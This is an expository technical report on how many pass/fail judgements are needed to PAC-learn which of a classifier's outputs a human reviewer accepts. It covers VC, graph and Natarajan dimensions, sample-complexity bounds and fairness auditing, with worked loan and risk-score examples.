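# How many pass/fail judgements it takes to learn which of a classifier's outputs a person accepts

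## The problem and what a PAC guarantee promises

Computational learning theory, a branch of computer science, studies how much data and computing time a program needs to learn a rule from examples. One of its central ideas is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). A PAC guarantee specifies how many examples are enough for a program to learn, with high probability, a rule that is wrong on only a small share of new cases. The theory applies directly to supervising automated decisions, where a person can mark some of a classifier's outputs as acceptable or unacceptable, but rarely all of them. The problem is to find how many marks a program needs before it can predict the rest.

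For example, a bank uses a classifier g to decide loan applications. For each application x, the output g(x) is either "approve" or "deny". The bank bought the classifier and cannot see how it works. A reviewer reads applications together with the classifier's decisions and gives each pair one judgement, 1 for pass or 0 for fail. The bank receives far more applications than the reviewer can read, so it wants a program that predicts the reviewer's judgements on the remaining pairs.

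The acceptability function, A, is the unknown rule that determines which pairs the reviewer passes. It takes the whole pair (x, g(x)) because the reviewer may pass an approval and fail a denial of the same application. One plausible account of A is that the reviewer forms a view of the right output, the intrinsic label f(x), and passes g(x) if it lies within some tolerance t of that label. For approve/deny decisions, the reviewer then passes g(x) exactly when it matches f(x). For a risk score from 1 to 10, a reviewer might accept a score that is one point off. In both cases the reviewer records only pass or fail and never writes down f(x).

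This way of posing the problem comes from research on fairness. Telukunta and Nadendla (2022), in *On Learning and Enforcing Latent Assessment Models using Binary Feedback*, modelled auditors who compare a classifier's output with their own hidden judgement and report only whether the output is fair. They had introduced the binary verdict a year earlier, in *Non-Comparative Fairness for Human-Auditing and Its Relation to Traditional Fairness Notions* (2021). They turned to human auditors because the many mathematical definitions of fairness conflict with one another, and the right choice among them depends on context. The 2022 paper also contains a theorem on the number of judgements and an experiment with crowd workers' predictions. Unlike this report, it writes 1 for an unfair output and ε for the tolerance.

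### Two classes of rules

A learning program chooses a rule from a hypothesis class, H, a limited set of rules that somebody fixes before the reviewer starts work. Two classes serve as the running example.

The first consists of conjunctions over 20 yes/no features of the application and the decision. A conjunction lists some of the features and predicts "pass" when every feature on the list is a yes. Each of the 20 features is either on the list or off it, so the class holds 2^20 = 1,048,576 rules. (The count would be 3^20, about 3.5 billion, if a rule could also demand that a feature be a no.)

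Telukunta and Nadendla give the example of an auditor who holds that a bank must grant a loan to anyone who has cleared all debts and has reasonable collateral. Suppose the reviewer agrees and also wants the bank to deny everyone else. A conjunction of three features captures this reviewer exactly: the classifier did not deny an applicant who meets both conditions, did not approve an applicant with debts, and did not approve an applicant without collateral. This works only if those three features are among the 20. If the features are bare facts such as "debts cleared", "has collateral" and "approved", no conjunction matches the reviewer's judgements. The reviewer passes the denial of an applicant with debts and no collateral, where all three facts are false. A conjunction that requires any of the three would fail that decision, and one that requires none of them would pass every decision,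 including the bad ones.

The other class consists of linear rules on 7 numerical features, say six numbers from the application and the classifier's output coded as a seventh. A linear rule multiplies each feature by a weight, adds an offset, and predicts "pass" when the total is zero or more. The weights can take any value, so this class is infinite and we can't measure its size by counting rules.

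### The definition

A case is an application paired with a decision. We assume that cases are drawn independently from a probability distribution D, which can be unknown. The error of a rule h is the probability that h disagrees with the acceptability function on a new case from D. The bank chooses an error target ε, the largest error it will tolerate, and a failure probability δ, the largest chance it will tolerate that the learned rule's error exceeds ε. In the running example, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.01.

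Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains why a realistic guarantee needs both allowances. The definition allows some error because learning the acceptability function exactly could require the reviewer to see every possible case, including very rare ones. It also allows some chance of failure because a random sample can be badly unrepresentative, so no procedure can be certain of keeping the error small.

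With these terms in place, the definition reads as follows:

> A hypothesis class H is PAC learnable if there are a learning algorithm and a function n(ε, δ) that meet the following condition for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, every distribution D and every acceptability function A in H. Given at least n(ε, δ) independent judgements of cases from D, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a rule whose error is at most ε.

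The smallest such n(ε, δ) is the sample complexity of the class. In practice, people usually use an upper bound on it, a number of judgements that is enough.

The algorithm and the number of judgements are fixed first, and must then work for every distribution and every target. The bank can therefore set its budget without knowing who will apply for loans or what the reviewer has in mind. The guarantee is meaningful because it holds for whatever small ε and δ the bank chooses. Telukunta and Nadendla use a weaker wording, which requires only that some positive ε and δ exist. Read literally, that wording allows a program that predicts "pass" for everything, because such a program meets the requirement at ε = 1 without a single judgement.

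The number of judgements is also separate from computing time. Valiant wanted both to stay manageable, and Servedio points out that a modest sample may be enough for a class even when finding a rule that fits the sample is computationally very hard. For conjunctions, the search is easy. The program starts with a rule that requires all 20 features, then removes every feature missing from any case the reviewer passed. If the reviewer's verdicts follow a conjunction, the remaining rule agrees with every judgement in the sample.

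### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee is about an average over cases, so it does not give the probability that the prediction for a particular applicant is right. If self-employed applicants make up 8 percent of cases, a learned rule could be wrong about all of them, right about nearly everyone else, and still meet an error target of 0.1. The share of wrong predictions in a small batch can also exceed ε by chance. For example, a rule with an error of exactly 0.1 will sometimes get 8 of the next 50 cases wrong.

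Rare failures cause a related problem. If the reviewer fails only 8 percent of the classifier's decisions, the rule "pass everything" has an error of 0.08 and meets the target, although it never finds a bad decision. The definition gives equal weight to passing a bad decision and failing a good one. A bank that mainly wants to catch bad decisions needs an ε well below the share of outputs that the reviewer fails.

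The failure probability is a property of the sampling procedure. If a hundred banks each drew their own sample and ran the same algorithm with δ = 0.01, we would expect at most about one to end up with a rule that misses the target, but no bank could tell from the guarantee alone whether its own rule had missed.

Finally, the new cases must come from the same distribution as the judged ones. Servedio gives the analogy of an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah, but may find that knowledge useless in a rain forest. For the bank, the distribution covers both the applications and the classifier's decisions, so a new version of the classifier can change the distribution even if the applicants stay the same.

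### When no rule in the class fits

The definition above assumes that A belongs to H, which is called the realizable case. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, notes that for a single distribution, it is enough for some rule in H to agree with A on the cases that occur. But a guarantee that covers every distribution must cover those concentrated on a single case, so some rule in H must agree with A everywhere.

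A bank will seldom be sure of this. The features may omit something the reviewer cares about, or the reviewer may mark the same case differently on different days. Agnostic learning drops the assumption. The distribution now produces cases together with their marks, and the marks need not follow any fixed rule at all. As Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, put it, near-perfect prediction may then be impossible, so the definition measures success against the best rule in the class. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned rule must satisfy

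error(h) ≤ (lowest error of any rule in H) + ε.

This makes ε a limit on the excess error rather than on the error itself. If the best linear rule disagrees with the reviewer on 7 percent of cases, an agnostic guarantee with ε = 0.1 allows the learned rule to be wrong on up to 17 percent. If the reviewer decided by tossing a coin, the best rule would be wrong half the time, and a learned rule that was wrong 60 percent of the time would still satisfy the guarantee.

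Empirical risk minimization works in both cases. It chooses the rule in H that disagrees with the fewest judgements in the sample. In the realizable case, that number is zero.

### Measuring the size of a class

A larger class is more likely to contain a rule that fits the reviewer, but it also contains more rules that fit the sample by chance. For an infinite class, the standard measure of size is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d, which is the size of the largest set of cases that the class shatters. A class shatters a set of k cases if its rules can produce all 2^k ways of marking those cases pass or fail. The class needs to shatter only one set of size d, not every set of that size.

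The simplest example is a threshold on a line. Suppose the classifier gives a score, and each rule predicts "pass" when the score is at or above some cutoff. A single score can pass or fail, since the cutoff can lie below it or above it. With two different scores, no cutoff passes the lower one and fails the higher one. The VC dimension is therefore 1, even though there are infinitely many cutoffs.

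The VC dimension of linear rules on 7 features is 8, which Sutherland (2025) proves in two parts in *Growth Functions and VC Dimension*. The first part gives 8 cases that the class shatters: the case in which all features are 0, and the 7 cases in which one feature is 1 and the others are 0. For any desired marking, the offset is +½ if the all-zero case should pass and −½ if it should fail, and each feature's weight is +1 if its case should pass and −1 if it should fail. The total for the all-zero case is the offset alone, which has the right sign. The total for each other case is its feature's weight plus the offset, and the offset is too small to change the weight's sign, so all 8 cases get the desired marks.

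The second part shows that for any set of 9 cases, there is some pass/fail labelling that no linear rule produces. Each case can be written as a list of 8 numbers, its 7 features followed by a constant 1. Nine such lists are always linearly dependent, so they add up to zero when multiplied by some coefficients that are not all zero. Because of the constant 1, the coefficients also add up to zero, so some are positive and some are negative. Suppose a linear rule passes the cases with positive coefficients and fails those with negative ones. If we multiply the rule's total for each case by that case's coefficient and add up the results, the sum must be zero because the lists cancel. But each passed case contributes zero or more, and each failed case contributes a negative total times a negative coefficient, which is more than zero. The sum would therefore have to be both zero and positive,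 so no such rule exists.

The VC dimension of a finite class is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of rules, since shattering d cases takes 2^d different rules. The conjunctions therefore have a VC dimension of at most 20, and they reach that limit on the 20 cases in which exactly one feature is a no. A conjunction fails such a case if it requires the missing feature and passes it otherwise, so every possible marking of the 20 cases matches some conjunction. The class of all possible rules on 20 yes/no features shatters the full set of 1,048,576 feature combinations, so with that class, judgements of some combinations carry no information about the others.

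The VC dimension also determines which classes are learnable at all. In 1989, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* that a single sample size can work for every distribution and every target exactly when the class's VC dimension is finite.

### Estimating only the pass rate

Sometimes the bank needs much less than a rule. It may only want to know what share of the classifier's decisions the reviewer would pass, and for this the hypothesis class plays no role. The calculation uses an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, and which MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* states for sums of independent random variables. For the average of n independent judgements, each 0 or 1, it takes a simple form. Let p be the true pass rate, p̂ the share of passes in the sample, and m a margin. Then

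P(|p̂ − p| ≥ m) ≤ 2·exp(−2nm²).

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most δ and solving for n gives n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2m²). With m = 0.1 and δ = 0.01 this is ln(200)/0.02, or about 264.9, so 265 judgements are enough. That number is the same for 10,000 applications as for 10 million, and it does not depend on how complicated the reviewer's standards are.

Knowing the pass rate is little help in predicting which outputs pass. Suppose the bank learns that the rate is 70 percent. Predicting "pass" every time is wrong in 30 percent of cases, and predicting "pass" at random 70 percent of the time is wrong in 42 percent. Two reviewers could both pass half of the outputs and disagree on every one.

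The same inequality also applies to checking a single rule that the bank fixes before the reviewer begins. In that case, 265 judgements are enough to estimate the rule's error to within 0.1, again with a failure probability of 0.01. Learning is harder because the program picks its rule after seeing the judgements. With a failure probability of 0.01 for each of the 1,048,576 conjunctions, about 10,000 could have an error on the sample that differs from their true error by 0.1 or more, and a program that looks for the best fit tends to pick ones that look better than they are. A guarantee for the learned rule therefore has to cover every rule the program might have picked.

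## Deciding what the pass/fail labels can teach

The bank may want to use the judgements to predict the verdict, which is whether the reviewer would pass the output g(x) on a new application, or to recover the intrinsic label f(x), which is the output the reviewer would have given. Predicting verdicts is enough to sort g's decisions into those that need attention and those that don't, but the bank needs f(x) to replace a bad decision with the reviewer's own. The same judgements serve both purposes equally well when the classifier has only two possible outputs, but when it has more, the bank may be able to predict every verdict and still not know f.

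### The tolerance model

In the model of Telukunta and Nadendla, where the reviewer passes outputs close enough to f(x), the acceptability function for an application x and an output y is

A(x, y) = 1 if dist(y, f(x)) < t, and 0 otherwise,

where dist measures how far apart two outputs are. The opposite coding in their 2022 paper, with 1 for a fail, has no effect on the number of judgements.

The inequality is strict, so an output at distance exactly t fails. For approve/deny decisions, we can set the distance to 0 if the outputs match and 1 if they differ. A reviewer with any t above 0 and up to 1 then passes only exact matches. For scores from 1 to 10, a reviewer with t = 1.5 passes any score up to one point off.

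Telukunta and Nadendla assume that the learner knows the distance but not f. They also treat the reviewer's biases as part of f, so f(x) is the reviewer's own answer and may not be the right one. This works for a bias that depends only on the application, such as racial bias, but less well for anchoring, which they also list. An anchored reviewer who would have scored an application 5 may settle on 7 after seeing the classifier's 8, so no single f(x) explains the verdicts. The bank can still learn to predict those verdicts, because the acceptability function takes the classifier's output as one of its arguments.

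### Two outputs

Suppose 1 means "approve", 0 means "deny", and the reviewer passes only exact matches. After a pass, f(x) = g(x). After a fail, f(x) = 1 − g(x), since there is only one other output. The bank can therefore turn every judgement into a full label. This doesn't work if the reviewer passes some borderline approvals that they would have denied.

Learning from pass/fail judgements also takes no more examples than learning from full labels. Let F be the class of candidate labelling rules for f. For a fixed classifier g, each rule h in F gives an acceptance rule that predicts "pass" when h(x) = g(x). These acceptance rules form the hypothesis class for predicting the verdict, and this class has the same VC dimension as F.

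To prove this, we take any k applications. A labelling rule h produces a list of k labels, and its acceptance rule produces a list of k verdicts, all zeros and ones. The two lists match where g approves and differ where g denies, so flipping the entries where g denies turns either list into the other. These positions are the same for every h, so different label lists always give different verdict lists. The labelling rules therefore produce all 2^k lists exactly when the acceptance rules do. This means the two classes shatter the same sets and have the same VC dimension.

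The standard proof that a finite VC dimension is enough for learning uses the same step. Ngo (2011), in *Vapnik-Chervonenkis Theorem and the Double Sampling Trick*, pairs each rule with its error region, the set of cases where the rule disagrees with the target. The argument works for any fixed function, so g can replace the target, however complicated g is. If f is a linear rule on six numbers from the application, the acceptance rules have VC dimension 7 even if g is a huge neural network.

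An acceptance rule predicts the wrong verdict on x exactly when h(x) ≠ f(x), so its error is the same whether we count wrong verdicts or wrong labels. The two problems therefore have the same sample complexity for every ε and δ. The reviewer's mistakes also carry over unchanged, since a flipped judgement becomes a flipped label.

All of this requires the bank to record g(x) next to each judgement. *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision* (2023) covers signals that depend on several hidden labels, such as whether two yes/no labels differ. Swapping 0 and 1 in both labels leaves that signal unchanged, so a learner can predict it perfectly and get every label wrong. The same problem would arise if the bank kept the judgements without g(x), because a fail would show only that f(x) and g(x) differ.

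### What a fail leaves open

With more than two possible outputs, a fail no longer identifies the label. *Towards Inclusive Fairness Evaluation via Eliciting Disagreement Feedback from Non-Expert Stakeholders* (Telukunta and Nadendla, 2023) gives the example of COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. If a non-expert critic agrees with a score of 8, their own score must be 8, but if they disagree, it could be any of the other nine. If the critic accepts any score within one point of their own, a pass is ambiguous too. Passing an 8 then means their own score is 7, 8 or 9, and failing it means their score is 1 to 6 or 10.

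This affects which fairness measures the bank or a court can calculate. Calibration, as the 2023 paper defines it, compares across groups how often the critic would also have given an 8 to people who got an 8 from the classifier. This is the pass rate among the 8s, so the judgements determine it exactly. Equal opportunity compares how often the classifier gave an 8 to people who would have got an 8 from the critic. Calculating this requires the critic's own scores for the failed outputs, so Telukunta and Nadendla can only bound it.

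For example, suppose the classifier gives 20 percent of a group an 8 and the critic passes half of those scores. Then 10 percent of the group have an 8 from both. The critic might have given everyone in the other 80 percent an 8, or none of them, so the equal opportunity rate could be anything from 0.10/(0.10 + 0.80), about 11 percent, to 100 percent. The lower figure is the bound in the paper. We can tighten it by using the verdicts on the other scores, since a critic who passed a 5 would not have given an 8. If the critic failed only a quarter of the other scores, the rate is at least 0.10/(0.10 + 0.20), or 33 percent.

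### A classifier that is always wrong

The two targets differ most when the classifier is always wrong. Suppose g gives scores from 1 to 10 and the reviewer fails every score. The rule "fail everything" then has zero error. The bank can check this rule with 44 judgements, because if the reviewer would pass more than 10 percent of outputs, the chance of 44 fails in a row is below 0.9^44, or just under 0.01.

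However, no number of judgements is enough to learn f. Suppose nine reviewers pass only exact matches, and on each application their intrinsic labels are the nine scores that g did not give, one per reviewer. All nine fail everything, so their data are identical and a learning program returns the same labelling rule for each of them. On each application, that rule can match at most one reviewer's label. Its error rates against the nine reviewers therefore add up to at least 8, so its error rate against at least one of them is 8/9 or more.

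*Learnability with Indirect Supervision Signals* (Wang, Ning and Roth, 2020) gives three conditions that together are enough to learn a label from an indirect signal. First, the class of candidate rules must not be too complex. Second, the true labelling rule must be among the best predictors of the signal. Third, any rule with wrong labels must predict the signal worse than the true rule does, by an amount at least proportional to its error. This third condition, called identifiability, fails in the example of the nine reviewers because wrong labels predict the verdicts just as well as right ones.

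Wang and colleagues also offer a test for this, called separation. It requires an application's true label and any other label the class allows for it to produce measurably different distributions of the signal. Approve and deny satisfy it because they lead to opposite verdicts on the same output. Intrinsic labels of 3 and 5 do not, because an output of 8 is certain to fail under both.

Knowledge about the reviewer can sometimes identify the right label after a fail. Liu and Dietterich (2014), in *Learnability of the Superset Label Learning Problem*, study learners that see only a set of candidate labels for each case, which is what a fail provides. They prove that empirical risk minimization cannot learn the labels if some rule in the class sometimes gives a wrong label but always gives one in the candidate set, since no data can then rule it out. But a wrong label that always remains in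 the candidate set does no harm if no rule in the class would choose it. If the bank knows that the reviewer gives every applicant either a 3 or an 8, a rejected 8 means 3. Without such knowledge, the bank has to change the procedure to let the learner choose which label to show.

How much this matters depends on how accurate the classifier g is. If the reviewer passes only exact matches, and 92 percent of the outputs pass, then g is itself a labelling rule with an error of 0.08.

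### Graph dimension and Natarajan dimension

Even when f is out of reach, the bank can try to predict verdicts, and the number of judgements then depends on the size of the acceptance class. The VC dimension measures classes of yes/no rules. For labelling rules with K possible outputs, there are two common generalizations, which Daniely, Sabato and colleagues (2013), in *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle*, trace to work by Natarajan in 1989:

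- The **graph dimension**, d_G, is the size of the largest set S with a reference labelling r that meets the following condition: for every subset T of S, some rule in F agrees with r on all of T and disagrees with r on all the rest of S.
- The **Natarajan dimension**, d_N, is the size of the largest set S with two reference labellings, r and r′, that differ on every case in S and meet this condition: for every subset T of S, some rule in F agrees with r on all of T and with r′ on all the rest of S.

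With two labels, a rule that disagrees with r must agree with r′, so d_N and d_G both equal the VC dimension. With more labels, matching r′ is a stricter requirement than differing from r, so d_N ≤ d_G.

The graph dimension suits pass/fail judgements because g can serve as the reference labelling. If the reviewer passes only exact matches and the acceptance rules for g shatter a set S, then for every subset T of S, some labelling rule agrees with g on T and disagrees with g on the rest of S. This is the condition in the definition with r = g, so for a fixed g the acceptance class has VC dimension at most d_G. Some classifier reaches this limit, namely one whose outputs match the reference labelling on the largest set that meets this condition.

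The limit still holds if the acceptance rules take the output as an argument. Daniely and colleagues consider the rules on pairs (x, y) that return 1 exactly when h(x) = y, and observe that the VC dimension of these rules equals d_G. A shattered set of pairs can't contain the same application with two different outputs, because no h gives both outputs. It therefore assigns one output to each of its applications, as a reference labelling does.

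The two dimensions can differ, and pass/fail judgements can then teach less than the reviewer's own labels. In an example adapted from Daniely and colleagues, a reviewer works from one of many numbered rulebooks, and for every possible set of applications, one rulebook flags exactly that set. The reviewer labels each flagged application with the rulebook's number and every other application "clear". With a pool of 10 applications, there are 1,024 possible labels. The label on a single flagged application identifies the rulebook, and therefore every other label, so the Natarajan dimension is only 1. But if the classifier outputs "clear" every time, a fail shows only that the reviewer flagged that one application. Any pattern of passes and fails is possible, so the acceptance rules shatter all 10 applications and the graph dimension is 10.

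The difference becomes extreme if the pool is infinite and there is a rulebook for every finite set. With full labels, 44 examples are enough in the running example. The learner predicts "clear" until it sees a flag, which identifies the rulebook. If flags make up more than 10 percent of cases, the chance of seeing none in 44 examples is below 0.01. With pass/fail judgements of a classifier that always outputs "clear", the acceptance class has infinite VC dimension, so by the theorem of Blumer and colleagues no number of judgements is enough for every distribution. *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification* (2025) credits Natarajan with discovering that a class can be learnable from full labels even though its graph dimension is infinite.

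This can't happen with a fixed, finite number of outputs. Daniely and colleagues cite a 1995 result that

d_N ≤ d_G ≤ 4.67 · log₂(K) · d_N.

For scores from 1 to 10, the graph dimension is at most about 15.5 times the Natarajan dimension. The rulebook example has d_G = log₂(K) · d_N, so any general bound must include the logarithmic factor. According to *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems* (2014), the graph dimension also essentially determines how many fully labelled examples guarantee success for every program that uses empirical risk minimization.

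### Any set of tolerated labels

The argument with the graph dimension covers exact matches. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *PAC Learning with Query Feedback*, prove a bound that also covers wider tolerances. They study a learner that asks whether an unknown label belongs to a chosen set and receives a yes or no. A verdict in the tolerance model is an answer of this kind. If the reviewer tolerates one point either way, showing an 8 amounts to asking whether f(x) is in {7, 8, 9}. For a labelling rule h and a set of labels S, they define the response

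r_h(x, S) = 1 if h(x) is in S, and 0 otherwise.

The response class contains r_h for every h in F, and its VC dimension is at most of order d_N · log K. This bound holds for any sets, so the tolerance may be lopsided. For example, the reviewer could accept scores that are two points too high but none that are too low.

The proof, which Hutton and colleagues credit to the language model GPT-6, counts lists of labels. Suppose the response class shatters q pairs, each an application with a set. It then produces 2^q different lists of answers. The labels that h gives to the applications determine all the answers, so F must produce at least 2^q different lists of labels on at most q applications. A bound by Haussler and Long limits the number of such lists to (e·q·K²/d_N)^d_N when there are at least d_N applications. (With fewer applications, a simple count gives q ≤ d_N · log₂ K.) Taking logarithms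 and writing a for q/d_N gives

a ≤ log₂ e + 2·log₂ K + log₂ a.

Since log₂ a grows much more slowly than a, a is at most on the order of log K. For K = 10, the inequality fails once a exceeds about 11.6, so the VC dimension is at most about 11.6·d_N. Liu and Dietterich's earlier bound for the same kind of class is 4·d_N·(ln d_N + 2·ln K). For d_N = 20 and K = 10, their bound is 608 and the newer one is 232.

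These bounds have to hold for every classifier and every labelling class with the given d_N, so a direct calculation for a particular case can give a much smaller bound. Suppose the reviewer scores risk by the applicant's debt alone and moves up one point at each of nine cutoffs that the bank doesn't know. This class has Natarajan dimension 9, so the general bound is 104. But if the classifier gives everyone an 8, the reviewer passes exactly the applicants whose debt lies in a certain interval. Blumer and colleagues show that intervals have VC dimension 2, since no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one. If the classifier uses all ten scores, the reviewer passes an interval of debts for each score. A shattered set can then include at most two applicants per score, so the VC dimension is at most 20.

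### Choosing the features

A learning program needs each application and decision as a set of features, which should include whatever the reviewer saw and might have used. In the data that Telukunta and Nadendla analysed in 2022, for instance, crowd workers saw a short description of a defendant's gender, age, race and criminal history. If the bank leaves out a fact that influenced the reviewer, two cases can have the same features but different marks, and no rule based on those features will fit both.

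For a single, unchanging classifier, the bank could in principle leave out g's output, because g(x) depends only on the application. But the rule would then have to account for the pattern of g's decisions as well as the reviewer's standards, and that pattern may be very complicated.

The learned function needs the classifier's output as an input if it is to judge more than one classifier. If the bank switches to a classifier that decides 15 percent of applications differently, a rule that ignores the output still predicts the same verdict for each application. But when the only decisions are approve and deny, and the reviewer passes only exact matches, changing a decision always reverses the verdict. A rule that was perfect for the old classifier would therefore be wrong on exactly that 15 percent.

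For linear rules, it also matters how the bank enters the output. Suppose the bank codes "approve" as +1 and "deny" as −1, and the reviewer passes approvals when s(x), a weighted total of six numbers plus an offset, is zero or more, and passes denials when it is negative. If the output is a seventh feature beside the six numbers, a linear rule can set different cutoffs for approvals and denials, but it can't reverse the effect of the other features, so if a higher income makes an approval more acceptable, it also makes a denial more acceptable.

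The solution is to multiply each of the six numbers by the output and keep the output itself as the seventh feature. The rule "pass when the output times s(x) is zero or more" is linear in these features, and it matches the reviewer except possibly on applications where s(x) is exactly zero. There are still 7 features, so the VC dimension is still 8. The linear rule also has its own offset, which can act as a tolerance. If the offset is a positive number c, the rule passes either decision when s(x) lies between −c and c. A bank that suspects the reviewer of applying unrelated standards to approvals and denials can add back the six unmultiplied numbers, which gives 13 features and a VC dimension of 14.

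With two outputs, the rule "pass when h(x) equals the output" gives a wrong verdict only where h(x) ≠ f(x), so its error is the same for every classifier as long as the applications come from the same distribution. With ten scores, the error can depend on the classifier, because a rule can predict every verdict on g's 8s correctly and still be wrong about whether the reviewer would pass a 3.

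## Counting judgements when every label is right

Once the bank has chosen its features and hypothesis class, it can calculate how many judgements to ask for. The calculation is simplest when the reviewer never mislabels a case and some rule in the class matches all of their verdicts.

### Counting the rules in a finite class

The learning program may return any rule that agrees with all n judgements. It can only miss the error target if a bad rule, one with an error above ε, also happens to agree with all of them. Blumer and colleagues bound the chance of this as follows:

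1. A bad rule agrees with the reviewer on a random case with probability less than 1 − ε.
2. The cases are independent, so the bad rule agrees with all n judgements with probability less than (1 − ε)^n.
3. Since 1 − ε ≤ e^(−ε), this probability is less than e^(−εn).
4. The class contains at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that at least one of them agrees with all n judgements is at most |H|·e^(−εn).
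5. Requiring this to be at most δ and taking logarithms gives

n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With this many judgements, every rule that still fits has an error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

For the 2^20 conjunctions, ln|H| is 13.86. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the bound is (13.86 + 4.61)/0.1 = 184.7, so 185 judgements are enough. Line 3 uses a slight approximation, and solving with (1 − ε)^n instead gives 176 judgements.

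A larger class needs relatively few extra judgements. Doubling the number of rules adds 7, and the 3^20 conjunctions that can also require a "no" need 266 in total. Reducing the failure probability from 0.01 to 0.001 adds 23. The error target ε matters much more, since halving it doubles the count.

The argument works for any kind of pass/fail rule. In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) apply it to programs that check a language model's reasoning step by step. Their training examples also mark the first faulty step, and a learned verifier counts as wrong if it misidentifies that step. The bound has the same form, because a bad verifier can still be chosen only if it makes no mistakes on n independent examples.

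### Counting patterns in an infinite class

For linear rules, ln|H| is infinite, so the bound is useless. But many of these rules are so similar that they agree on every case in a sample. The growth function, Π_H(m), is the largest number of different pass/fail patterns that the rules in H can produce on m cases. For a cutoff on a single score, Π_H(m) is m + 1, because the pattern depends only on how many of the m scores lie below the cutoff.

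Sauer's lemma limits the growth function for any class of VC dimension d:

Π_H(m) ≤ C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of m. When m is at least d, this sum is at most (em/d)^d. For d = 8 and 100 cases, the limit is about 2 × 10^11 patterns, out of more than 10^30 conceivable ones.

The proof removes one case, x, and counts the patterns on the other m − 1. Each of these patterns extends to x in one way or both, so the total is the number of patterns on the m − 1 cases plus the number that extend both ways. The patterns that extend both ways have VC dimension at most d − 1, because if they shatter some set, the full class shatters that set with x added. The limit for (m, d) is therefore the sum of the limits for (m − 1, d) and (m − 1, d − 1). The sums of binomial coefficients follow the same recursion, as in Pascal's triangle.

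Replacing |H| by Π_H(n) in the earlier proof isn't enough, because two rules can give the same marks on the sample and have very different errors on new cases, so a pattern of marks has no well-defined error. The double-sample argument avoids this problem by using a hypothetical second sample of n cases, which the reviewer never has to mark.

Suppose some bad rule agrees with all n real judgements. We expect it to make more than εn mistakes on the imaginary sample, and if n ≥ 2/ε, it makes at least εn/2 there with probability at least one half. The chance that some bad rule agrees with all the real judgements is therefore at most twice the chance that some rule makes no mistakes on the real sample and at least εn/2 on the imaginary one.

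Now fix all 2n cases and shuffle them at random between the two samples. A rule that makes k mistakes in total has all of them in the second sample with probability at most 2^(−k), which is at most 2^(−εn/2) if k is at least εn/2. Only the patterns on these 2n cases matter, and there are at most Π_H(2n) of them. Adding up their probabilities gives

P(some bad rule survives) ≤ 2 · Π_H(2n) · 2^(−εn/2).

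By Sauer's lemma, Π_H(2n) grows only like a power of n, while the last factor shrinks exponentially, so the product eventually falls below any δ. Blumer and colleagues turn this into an explicit formula. Any program that returns a rule from H that fits all the judgements meets the target if

n ≥ max( (4/ε)·log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε)·log₂(13/ε) ).

For linear rules on 7 features, d is 8. The first term is 306 and the second is 640 × 7.02 ≈ 4,494.3, so 4,495 judgements are enough.

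The formula is convenient but gives a larger number than necessary. If we put the sum of binomial coefficients into the double-sample bound and solve for n numerically, 1,728 judgements are enough. For a finite class, counting the rules can give a much smaller number. The conjunctions have VC dimension 20, for which the formula gives 11,236 judgements, while counting the rules gives 185.

A proof for one particular class can also give a much better bound. Suppose the reviewer passes a case when each of four numbers lies within its own range. These rules are boxes in four dimensions, and Blumer and colleagues show that they have VC dimension 8, the same as the linear rules. The program returns the smallest box that contains all passed cases. This box always lies inside the true one, so its only mistakes are cases near the true box's eight sides.

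To bound these mistakes, we draw a strip along the inside of each side, wide enough to have probability ε/8. (If the whole box has probability below ε, the error is below ε anyway.) If every strip contains a judged case, the learned box reaches into all eight strips and its error is at most ε. The chance that some strip contains no judged case is at most 8·e^(−εn/8), so (8/ε)·ln(8/δ) judgements are enough, which is 535 in the running example.

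### A lower bound from rare cases

Upper bounds show how many judgements are enough, and a simple argument from Blumer and colleagues shows how many are necessary. Suppose two rules in the class agree on a common case and disagree on a rare one, whose probability is just above 0.1. If the rare case never appears in the sample, both rules fit. The program then returns the same answer whichever rule the reviewer follows, so it gets the rare case wrong under one of them and misses the target. The chance that 43 draws all give the common case is about 0.9^43, or 0.0108, which is more than the 0.01 allowed. The bank therefore needs at least 44 judgements, unless the program makes random choices. The usual formula, ((1 − ε)/ε)·ln(1/δ), gives a slightly lower minimum of 41.4.

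That formula does not depend on the class. In 1989, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, proved a bound that grows with the VC dimension. For ε ≤ 1/8, δ ≤ 1/100 and d ≥ 2, every learning program needs at least

n ≥ (d − 1) / (32ε)

judgements, however much computing power it has and whatever kind of rule it returns.

The proof starts with d cases that the class shatters. One of them gets probability 1 − 8ε, and the other d − 1 share the remaining 8ε equally. With ε = 0.01 and d = 8, the common case makes up 92 percent of draws and each of the seven rare cases just over 1 percent. Because the class shatters these cases, judgements of some of them don't help predict the labels of the others.

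Suppose the sample contains at most half of the rare cases. Averaged over all the ways the reviewer might mark them, the program is wrong on half of the rare cases it has not seen, which is at least a quarter of all the rare cases. Its average error is therefore at least 8ε/4 = 2ε. If the program gets the common case right, its error is at most 8ε, so for the average to be at least 2ε, the error must exceed ε with probability at least 1/7.

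With (d − 1)/(32ε) judgements, we expect only (d − 1)/4 draws to be rare cases. A standard inequality then shows that the sample misses at least half of the different rare cases with probability more than 0.07. The chance of missing the error target is therefore more than 0.07 × 1/7 = 0.01.

For linear rules on 7 features, this bound is only 7/3.2, or about 2 judgements. With ε = 0.1, the common case has a probability of just 0.2 and the rare ones about 0.11 each, so a small sample will find most of the rare cases. The simpler argument's limit of about 41 is therefore the stronger one in the running example. The bound based on the VC dimension exceeds it only when d reaches 134.

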